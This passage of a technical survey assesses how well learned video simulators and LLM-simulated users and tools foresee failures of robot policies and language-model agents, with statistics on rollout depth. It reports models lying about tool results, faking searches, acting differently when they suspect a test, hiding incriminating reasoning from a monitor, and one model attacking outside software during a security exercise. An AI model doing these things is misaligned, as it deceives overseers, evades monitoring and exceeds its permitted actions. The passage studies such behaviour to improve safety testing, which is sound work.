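The two simulators that got the direction right could easily have done so by chance. A fall of 20 points is a difference of two runs out of ten. If a simulated policy's true success rate were 50% at both angles, about a quarter of such tests would still show a fall at least that large. About two of the seven simulators would therefore be expected to show one even if the angle made no difference in any of them. A developer who had tested the real policy at −60° and relied on any of the seven to predict its performance at −80° would have missed a complete failure.

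Over all 60 pairs, the best simulator for each kind of change predicted the direction correctly 69% of the time for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size. The rerun scored 95% to 100%. Guessing would score a little under 50%, because predicting no change counts as wrong. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the simulator predicted too small a change.

The 420 comparisons behind that last figure are not independent, because all seven simulators were tested on the same 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also selected only pairs in which the reference success rate changed, so a simulator that exaggerated every change would have looked better on them.

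A simulator can also understate a change because it is too pessimistic. In the LIBERO environment, turning a book from 40° to 50° lowered one policy's success rate from 100% to 70%. Three simulators missed the change because they predicted 0% at both angles. DreamDojo was similarly pessimistic about a task with a tin of soup. It predicted that three policies would fail to grasp the tin in 98% to 100% of runs, but the actual failure rates in LIBERO were 18% to 36%.

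### From thirty seconds to two minutes

In closed loop, it is hard to tell whether a wrong outcome comes from an early error or a late one. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, avoided this problem by replaying recorded actions in open loop and comparing the generated video with what the real robot did. Their recordings last about two minutes and contain many attempts in a row at picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water or closing drawers. About 40% of the attempts fail. They tested seven simulators, five on robots and the other two only on recordings of human hands.

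Some simulators showed success where the real robot failed. In one recording, the real gripper closes without grasping the fruit, while the generated video shows a clean grasp. Training on successful attempts is a known cause of this bias, but the simulators for AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, had also trained on recordings in which about a fifth of the attempts failed or were clumsy.

The next table gives two of the scores for AgiBot G2, each out of 100. The outcome score is the share of statements about the real result, such as "the green cup is in the gripper", that a VLM judges to be true of the generated video. The position score measures whether the arms and objects stay where they were in the recording.

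| Simulator | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 s | Position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

Every simulator got worse after the first 30 seconds, and the scores for whole recordings understate the decline because they include those seconds. If the attempts were spread evenly over the two minutes, Cosmos 3's outcome score for the last 90 seconds was about 27.

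The simulators' ranking also changed. On a combined score that also covers image quality around the objects, Cosmos 3 came second over the first 30 seconds and last over whole recordings, while IRASim went from last to second. Choosing a simulator by its short rollouts can therefore be a mistake, as it was for Singh's walking robot.

The outcome scores look even weaker next to a forecast that every attempt will succeed, which would be right about 60% of the time because about 40% of attempts fail. The comparison is rough, since one attempt can have several statements to check and a failed attempt can still satisfy some of them, but both points would, if anything, raise the forecast's score. Only GE-Sim 2.0 beat that forecast in the first 30 seconds, and over whole recordings it only about matched it. On YAM, another two-armed robot, three of the five simulators scored above 60 in the first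 30 seconds, but only Cosmos 3 did so over whole recordings, with 63.

The tests with human hands also suggest that a simulator can get an outcome score in the fifties with little ability to predict outcomes. One simulator, JointControlVideo, had an outcome score of 55 over the first 30 seconds and 56 over whole recordings, but its position score fell from 57 to 24. A simulator that can no longer track the hand's position can hardly predict what the hand will achieve, so much of its outcome score is probably due to chance.

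The simulators tracked the arms much better than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the position of the arms and 45 for the position of the objects, and every other simulator also scored higher on the arms. This fits the Veo results, where the confirmed predictions were mostly about where the arm would go. A video can show the arm moving exactly as commanded and still get the outcome wrong. In one test, the simulated arm closely followed the recording, but the drawer stayed open, although the real robot had closed it.

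GE-Sim 2.0's lead may not carry over to other robots. Over the first 30 seconds, it led in the combined score by 20 points on AgiBot G2 but by only 7 on YAM. Its base model had already been trained on an earlier AgiBot robot.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured decline over time, but only in image quality. It compared generated and real video in eight-second intervals up to 40 seconds, or 40 successive batches of ten frames. The frames were scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Of five simulators without a long-term memory, one built on Stable Video Diffusion had the best score in the first eight seconds (143) and the worst in every later interval (381 to 423).

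Adding memory helped another of the simulators a great deal. Ma and colleagues gave it permanent access to the first frame and a compressed record of what had happened since. This lowered its score over the last eight seconds from 317 to 122, where lower is better. With access to the first frame, a simulator is less likely to get the cup's appearance or the table's position wrong. The frames still got worse over time, and even a sharp frame can show the wrong outcome.

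Their benchmark, WMBench, also covers outcomes. More than 100 teams submitted simulators to a public challenge, and Ma and colleagues joined 324,000 short generated segments into complete closed-loop episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. Human raters scored each episode 3 for the right outcome in a realistic video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a stable video, and 0 for the wrong outcome in an incoherent video.

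Comparing these scores with automatic measures of video quality shows which measures identify a good simulator. The best guide was how well objects kept their appearance, with a correlation of 0.88. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. A developer who selected simulators by that measure would favour those that ignore the robot's actions.

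Ma and colleagues also trained a VLM to replace the human raters. Its scores matched theirs for 88% of videos and were within one point for 99%. But a one-point error can make a correct prediction count as incorrect, because a score of 2 means that the simulator predicted the right outcome and a score of 1 means that it predicted the wrong one.

### What carries over to vehicles

All these results come from robots that handle objects and are a poor guide to cars. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists GAIA-3, a driving simulator from the British company Wayve, among the world models whose developers name policy evaluation as a use. That is much weaker evidence than a measurement of how closely simulated drives match real ones.

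Measuring that agreement is also harder for cars, because their serious failures are rare. Robot policies in the studies above often fail in a large share of trials, so developers can learn a lot from a few dozen runs. But if one driving policy caused a crash on one trip in 10,000 and another on one trip in 20,000, a developer would need roughly 240,000 real trips with each policy before the difference in crashes was twice as large as its typical random variation. A simulator can run that many trips, but few developers could run as many on the road to check the simulator's ranking. They would have to compare more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, and show separately that these predict crashes.

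The useful duration of a simulation may also differ between robots and vehicles. For a robot arm, eight seconds can cover an entire attempt to pick something up. A car at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time. This is long enough to test how the car responds to a pedestrian who steps into the road, but often too short to show the consequences of choosing the wrong lane before a junction.

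Errors should build up more slowly over long rollouts in hybrid simulators such as OmniDreams than in pure video simulators. Hybrid simulators leave the traffic and physics to a conventional simulator, so a mistake in a generated image can't make another car vanish from the traffic or drift through a wall. The mistake can still make the driving policy brake for a car that isn't there, and the test then continues from a position the real car would never have reached. The other drivers also behave only as realistically as the conventional simulator makes them.

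### Which studies varied the length of a rollout

Only two studies, by Duan and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, scored the same simulators at several durations, and both compared the simulators' output with recorded video. The studies that let a policy react to the simulator used rollouts that were either a fixed length or about as long as the task, so they can't show how quickly a simulator loses its ability to foresee a policy's failures. The durations below also don't measure depth, because the simulators generate different amounts of video per prediction.

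| Study | Duration of a rollout | Predicted well | Predicted badly | Length varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo study | 8 seconds | Ranking of policies; some unsafe movements | Success rates (too low); contact with small objects | No |
| Quevedo and colleagues (WorldGym) | Up to hundreds of actions | Ranking of policies; arm movements | Success rates for unfamiliar actions (too high); handling of objects | No |
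| Jeon and colleagues (*RoboWorld*) | 30 seconds | Ranking of eight policies | Ranking was less accurate with success-or-failure scoring | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (*WorldFailBench*) | 1.2 times the reference run | Success rates, to some extent, by the best simulator | Kind and stage of failure; effect of small changes in the scene | No, except to check that failed runs had enough time |
| Duan and colleagues (*WorldOracle*) | 10 seconds to 2 minutes, open loop | Arm movements, especially in the first 30 seconds | Movement of objects; outcomes of attempts | Yes |
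| Ma and colleagues (*GigaWorld-1*) | Up to 40 seconds for image quality | Images, when the simulator had a memory | Images after the first 8 seconds in simulators without one | Yes, for image quality only |

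## How well do simulated conversations and tools foresee the failures of language-model agents?

Hardly any of the robot studies varied how long a policy ran inside the simulator, but several studies of text-based agents have measured how consistent a simulator stays over more turns. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the most thorough comparison of simulated and real failures, mostly avoids the problem of staying consistent over many turns by keeping its rollouts very short.

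### A language model in place of a user, a tool or a computer

An LLM playing a user receives a description of a person and what they want, reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. An LLM playing a tool receives the tool's documentation and the agent's call, and writes what the tool would have returned. An LLM playing a whole computer must also keep track of what the agent has changed, so that a deleted file stays deleted. Each reply counts as one step, whether it is the word "done" or a 400-line error log, so two rollouts with the same number of steps can differ widely in how much the simulator had to make up.

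Suppose an airline's real booking tool rejects dates that put the day first, but an LLM simulating the tool accepts one and returns a booking number. The transcript now contains a booking that the airline never made, and every later reply has to be consistent with it. The real tool would have returned an error message, and the agent might then have guessed at a correction and booked the wrong week. The tester never sees that failure, because the simulated run looks sensible.

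Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues built an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in 2023. One LLM simulated the tools and another assessed whether the agent had done something harmful. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world. The rest were false alarms, which a developer can rule out by checking. The figure doesn't measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

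Simulated users are now a routine part of safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated users who are deliberately difficult. Each conversation changes with the model's answers, so it can reveal problems that a fixed script would never reach. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

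### Consistency over many turns

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of simulator accuracy by turn. It compares ordinary LLMs, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage by repeatedly replacing blanks. Both kinds simulate text environments for agents. The diffusion models passed 96.8% of checks on the state of the simulated world in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25. The ordinary LLMs went from 96.1% to 89.4%.

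These declines are gentle, but in both cases the failure rate rose by a factor of more than 2.5. If failures were independent, the fill-in models would pass ten checks in a row 72% of the time early in a run and 42% of the time late in one.

In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much steeper declines on a harder test. They wrote six small artificial worlds in which a program applies the rules exactly, and had LLMs predict what would change in each successive stretch of time. Their score, F1, is 1 when a model names exactly the changes that occur, with the right new values, and falls with every change the model misses or makes up.

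| What the LLM had to go on | F1 at the start | F1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Rough description, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Rough description, true changes reported after every action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Without feedback, a model has to build on its own earlier predictions, as in any rollout. The long decline almost disappears when the model gets feedback. Part of that benefit comes from starting each prediction from the true state, and part probably comes from learning the missing rules along the way, but this comparison can't separate the two. Long jumps remained unreliable even with feedback. The models scored only about 0.15 when they had to predict 48 time units ahead in a single step.

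With rough descriptions, the models scored low mostly because they got values wrong. They were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than the resulting numbers (0.03 to 0.15). A simulator like this might correctly predict that an agent's payment changes an account balance but get the new balance wrong, so it could miss that the next payment would overdraw the account. Five of the eight models were fast, low-cost versions, so the best current models may well score higher.

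The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their setups differed. The first trained its fill-in simulators on about 239,000 recorded runs from nine environments, while Chen and colleagues gave general-purpose models an unfamiliar world and required exact values. The setting also mattered in *From Word to World* (2025), whose simulators stayed consistent over long rollouts in well-structured environments but drifted in open-ended ones. Starting a rollout from real search results, instead of ones the simulator invented, raised one agent's consistency with the real environment from 56% to nearly 100%.

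### One new reply to a real conversation

Deployment Simulation takes the idea of a real starting point further by using ChatGPT conversations between real users and the current model. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that point (the prefix), and have the new model write the next reply. An LLM grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, and the team compares the two rates.

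The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was a real test, because the team made the others after the fact. The team filed this forecast on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised it on 20 April, after the release but still blind to the outcomes, which no one on the team looked at until the next day.

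Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected the mistakes and published the results from before and after the correction, which readers can check because the forecasts had been saved.

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail.

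The difficult prompts were a weak baseline here. They missed six of the 13 cases, while always predicting an increase would have missed five. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they could not indicate a direction. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right and the prompts got two.

Selecting the cases by how much the real rate changed also makes the simulation look better than it is, because a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The cases where the simulation predicted a large change are a more useful test. Going by the published (rounded) figures, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of all 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of these, and in seven the real change was also that large. Such a prediction is therefore worth taking seriously,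 though the real rate may change little.

### The last model's rate as a rival

Persistence, the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did, was a much stronger baseline. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for three categories where the simulation did better and three where it did worse.

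| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did well in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. It did worst in the last row, on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast was 21 times too low, whereas GPT-5.2's rate would have been only about three times too low as a forecast.

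Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat persistence in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Some of this pattern is automatic, because persistence is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and is very hard to beat when rates change less than that.

The reported correlation between simulated and real rates over three releases is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real ones, and GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87.

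The typical error is still modest. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. That is close enough for many release decisions, unless the forecast is one of the occasional large misses.

### Was it the conversations or the copy of ChatGPT?

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. If $S_{\text{old}}$ is its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $S_{\text{own}}$ its simulated rate on its own conversations, and $R$ its real rate, then

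$$\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{R} = \underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{own}}}}_{\text{prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{own}}}{R}}_{\text{environment}}$$

Without any error, both factors would be 1. A forecast can also be perfect by luck if the two errors cancel, as with a prefix factor of 2 and an environment factor of 0.5.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies through a different software system from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this.

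The prefix factor measures the error introduced by testing a new policy on states that an old one reached. That error was small here, probably because each GPT-5 model differs fairly little from the last and people use them for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it will stay small after a big jump in capability.

### Why one reply was enough

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of a single reply and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

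This is not very surprising, because the forecast is a rate per reply. Real conversations vary in length, so a random sample already includes replies from late in long ones. Simulating the user would mainly help with failures that the new model causes over several turns. For instance, the new model might slowly encourage a delusion that the old model would have challenged at the start, so the old model's conversations would never contain the later stages. If such failures are a small share of all misbehaviour, leaving them out would barely change the overall rates, even if they are serious.

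Simulations can also miss rare failures because they sample too few conversations. OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The evidence that the method can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release, but the team ran that search only afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the team searched the real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour, so that model couldn't test whether the simulation would miss one.

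Outsiders can't use private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. It still indicated which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of comparisons, only slightly better than guessing.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

The hundreds of tool calls in a coding agent's run are harder to simulate, because many of the replies depend on files, servers and other people's work. Williams and colleagues tested their tool simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. As in chat, they kept the real history and regenerated only the agent's last turn. But that turn can contain many tool calls, so the simulator may have to predict many replies in a row.

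Besides the copied code and the database of earlier calls, the LLM that simulates the tools can use what the tools returned in the original run, including temporary faults such as a dropped connection. It can also read live network services without changing them and run commands in the copied code. The replies it gets by running commands aren't predictions, so the true depth of prediction depends on how often the agent reaches beyond the copied code.

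To measure realism, the team gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared history and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI's system cards give somewhat lower figures. The simulated run won 47.5% of the time in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The judge for GPT-5.6 Sol was a newer model, so the drop may not mean that the simulator got worse.

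A simulator can pass this test and still be useless for forecasting serious failures, because they are so rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks in which the monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, or about once in every 740 tasks, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. If a simulator's tools never returned the "access denied" message that prompts an agent to look for a way round, all 73 failures could be missing from the simulation and the judge's score would hardly change.

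*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes a similar argument about simulated websites. A predicted shop page can reproduce nearly all of the real page's text but leave out the product the agent is looking for, causing the agent to fail. The paper proposes judging simulators by whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. Training simulators towards that goal reduced a tendency of simulated tests to make weak agents look better than they are.

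The most relevant check on simulated failure rates is to simulate a model already in use. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of the real ones. This is more direct evidence for the simulator than the judge's verdict, although margins of error are wide when the behaviour is rare.

### Forecasts in later system cards

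OpenAI has since published forecasts with new models, but their accuracy has been hard to check. In April 2026, for example, the GPT-5.5 card forecast that 0.056% of replies would break the rules on harassment. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. It says it will prioritise such checks. A weather centre that had changed its model would run the new one on the old dates, but it would also still have the old model's scores.

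For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed its forecasting method to compare a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The comparison predicted that the new model would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content, 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, and 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct.

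One later forecast has a published outcome. The simulation of Codex tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its staff used the model. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on the old model's data. The result is still encouraging because it concerns an agent with tools and the kind of failure that developers most want to know about.

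By contrast, the forecast for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was for fewer serious failures. On the same 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but better behaviour is not the only possible explanation.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or more recklessly if it thinks nothing is at stake. Robot simulators don't have this problem. One of the main reasons to start from real conversations is that they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and searched it for any thinking about graders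 or oversight.

| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The simulated conversations were almost indistinguishable from real ones by these measures. A reply in the online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed, can make a model suspect it is being tested even in real use.

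The results are worse with simulated tools. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models produced the original runs, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI checked whether this could explain Astra's better record by excluding every task in which either model voiced suspicion. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but the check couldn't account for suspicion the models didn't write down. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Comparing the simulation with real use wouldn't reveal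 this if the same monitor scored both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had the same difficulty with fully simulated tools. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and other LLMs wrote every tool reply. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

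Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about real networks. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do, so a model's actions can be harmful even when it believes its environment is simulated.

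## What rollout depth supports which safety claim?

The 60 runs in which Astra attacked outside targets are good evidence that it can do so, but weak evidence of how often it would on a real network. Most simulated results likewise support some claims better than others. A tester may want to show that a failure is possible, that one policy fails less than another, how often a policy fails, or that it never fails. A rollout depth that works for one of these purposes can be far too deep for another.

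### Finding a failure

To prove that a robot arm can drop a cup, a tester needs only one real run in which it does. The tester uses the simulator only to choose which runs to try, so rollouts can be as deep as the tester likes, but deeper rollouts produce more false alarms. If about 70% of simulated failures are genuine, as reviewers judged for ToolEmu, the tester needs about 1.4 checks per real failure. If only 5% are genuine, the tester needs 20. Twenty checks may be practical for a coding agent in a disposable copy of a repository, but not for a robot in a kitchen that somebody has to rebuild each time.

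One successful attempt on the real arm doesn't prove that the simulator's predicted failure was a false alarm. If the arm drops the cup in 10% of attempts from a given start, the tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop.

Failures deep in a rollout are also harder to confirm. The real policy may take a different path from the start and never reach the state in which the simulated arm failed. The tester can stage that state by hand, as the Veo study did with props, but a staged failure shows only that the policy handles the state badly. The simulated steps leading up to it are weak evidence that the policy would get there on its own.

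### Ranking policies

Suppose policy A really drops 10% of cups and policy B drops 15%. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to both rates still ranks A first. Another simulator adds 2 points to A's rate and takes 4 from B's, which gives 12% and 11%. Its rates are much more accurate, but it picks the wrong policy. In general,

$$\text{simulated gap} = \text{real gap} + (\text{error for B} - \text{error for A})$$

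so a ranking needs errors that affect the policies alike.

If we don't know how similar the simulator's errors are for two policies, the simulated gap needed to guarantee their order grows in proportion to depth. The earlier bound limits the error in each policy's failure probability to $He$, where $H$ is the depth and $e$ is the average one-step error in total variation, so the gap can be wrong by up to $2He$. With $e = 0.0005$, the simulated gap must exceed 2 percentage points at a depth of 20 and 20 points at a depth of 200.

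A simulator's errors are usually more similar across policies than in this worst case, which is why several robot simulators rank policies well over whole tasks. The errors are less likely to be similar if one policy was trained inside the simulator, or if the policies fail for different reasons. A simulator that models arm movements accurately but slipping poorly will make a policy whose main fault is a weak grip look better than it is.

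A developer can test how deep a simulator's rankings hold by using policies whose order by real failures is already known, including two that are close. The developer ranks them by simulated failures up to depths of 10, 20, 50 and so on, and trusts rankings of new policies only up to the depth at which the close pair stays in the correct order. Starting all the policies from the same states makes the comparison less noisy, just as weather centres compare rival models on the same dates.

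### Estimating a failure rate

To support a claim about a failure rate, the simulator's predicted rate has to be accurate in absolute terms at the depth the claim covers, and a correction measured at one depth may not work at another. For example, a simulator might predict that 5% of lifts fail within 20 steps and 12% within 200 steps, when the real rates are 6% and 30%. Multiplying by 1.2 corrects the 20-step rate but raises the 200-step rate only to about 14%.

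A tester can estimate the correction by running some trials in both places. Say an arm attempts 100 lifts on the real system and the same 100 in the simulator, and drops 30 real cups and 18 simulated ones. Over 2,000 simulated lifts in total, it drops 20%. The simulator missed 12 points on the paired lifts, so the corrected estimate is 32%. If $f$ is a simulated result and $y$ a real one, with $M$ simulated runs and $n$ pairs,

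$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the tester chooses the paired trials at random from the same range of situations as the rest. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. With unlimited simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $y - f$, whose variance is

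$$\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results. If real and simulated results vary equally, this is smaller than $\sigma_y^2$, the variance without a simulator, only when $\rho$ is above 0.5.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method with a real robot arm and a conventional physics simulator. The arm had to pick up and put down toy kitchen objects, and each trial received a score between 0 and 1. They paired 60 real evaluations with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands more simulations.

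| Policy and setting | Correlation of paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on a tomato, tried on many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, object in one of four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, the hardest position left out | −0.05 | none |

The last row uses the same robot, policy and simulator as the one above it. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but couldn't predict the small differences among the easy ones. Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 additional runs, but their most efficient method gained little more after about 5,000.

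A saving of a quarter is modest, and a learned simulator might save more or less. Its correlation with reality should fall as deeper rollouts drift further from the real runs, so at some depth the simulations will stop saving any trials. Developers could find that depth by calculating the correlation separately for failures up to each depth.

### Showing that failures are absent

Suppose 3,000 rollouts produce no failures. If each had a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3/3,000, so the tester can be 95% confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is an example of the "rule of three", which gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ rollouts without a failure.

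The real rate can be higher by as much as $He$:

$$P_{\text{real}} \le \frac{3}{n} + He$$

The table again assumes a per-step mismatch of 0.0005. Its last column gives the number of clean runs on the real system that would support the same claim without a simulator.

| Depth | Limit on real rate, 3,000 clean rollouts | Limit, 3 million clean rollouts | Clean real runs for the same limit as 3,000 rollouts |
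|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 271 |
| 200 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 29 |

Using a thousand times more compute barely changes the result. At a depth of 200, even an unlimited number of perfect rollouts gives only about as much evidence as 30 clean real runs. Lowering the limit to 0.2% at that depth with 3,000 rollouts would require a mismatch of 0.000005.

The figure of 0.0005 is invented, and a tester would struggle to find the true one. The mismatch is the difference between the simulator's probability distribution over the next state and the real one. To sample the real distribution directly, the tester would have to return the robot to exactly the same state thousands of times. Video makes this harder because a camera almost never records the same image twice, so even two sets of samples from identical distributions would share almost no images.

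Measuring the mismatch between the simulator and reality gains nothing over testing the agent in real runs, even in the easiest case. Suppose the simulator's only fault is that it leaves out one easily recognized event, such as a handle snapping. To show that this event happens in fewer than 0.0005 of steps, the tester needs 6,000 real steps in which it doesn't occur. That is 30 runs of 200 steps, and 30 real runs with no failures already limit the failure rate to 10% without the simulator.

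Paired trials are the practical substitute. The tester runs the policy in the simulator and in the real world from the same starts, then counts the real failures that the simulator missed. This measures the error at the relevant depth and ignores harmless differences. However, it doesn't reduce the number of real runs needed to support a claim that failures are absent. If the simulator misses no failure in 300 random pairs, the tester can put the rate of missed failures below 1%, but if none of the 300 real runs failed, those runs alone put the total failure rate below 1%. For this kind of claim, a simulator is mainly useful for finding failures that engineers can fix before the real runs begin.

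Random rollouts can also miss rare conditions. If one lift in 5,000 involves a wet cup, there is a 55% chance that 3,000 random rollouts contain none. The 0.1% limit would still be correct, but it allows 1,000 dropped cups in a million lifts, so the agent could drop all of the roughly 200 wet cups in those lifts and stay within it. A tester can deliberately simulate 3,000 lifts of wet cups, but only if somebody has thought of wet cups and the simulator's training data includes some. The paired real trials have to include them too.

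Engineers may want a stricter standard in industries where one failure can be catastrophic. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, proposes that, for every action it suggests, a model controlling a power grid or a data centre's cooling must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't. Ensemble disagreement doesn't meet this standard, because Ghosh counts it as a diagnostic and not a guarantee. Older engineering models had proven error limits, but only for predictions seconds ahead.

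### Measuring a skill horizon for failures

The robot studies don't report the rollout depth at which a simulator stops being informative about a policy's failures. The procedure below is a proposed way to measure it, based on forecasting practice. Nobody appears to have tried it in full.

1. Define the failure before testing, in terms that a sensor or a camera can settle, and fix the depths to score.
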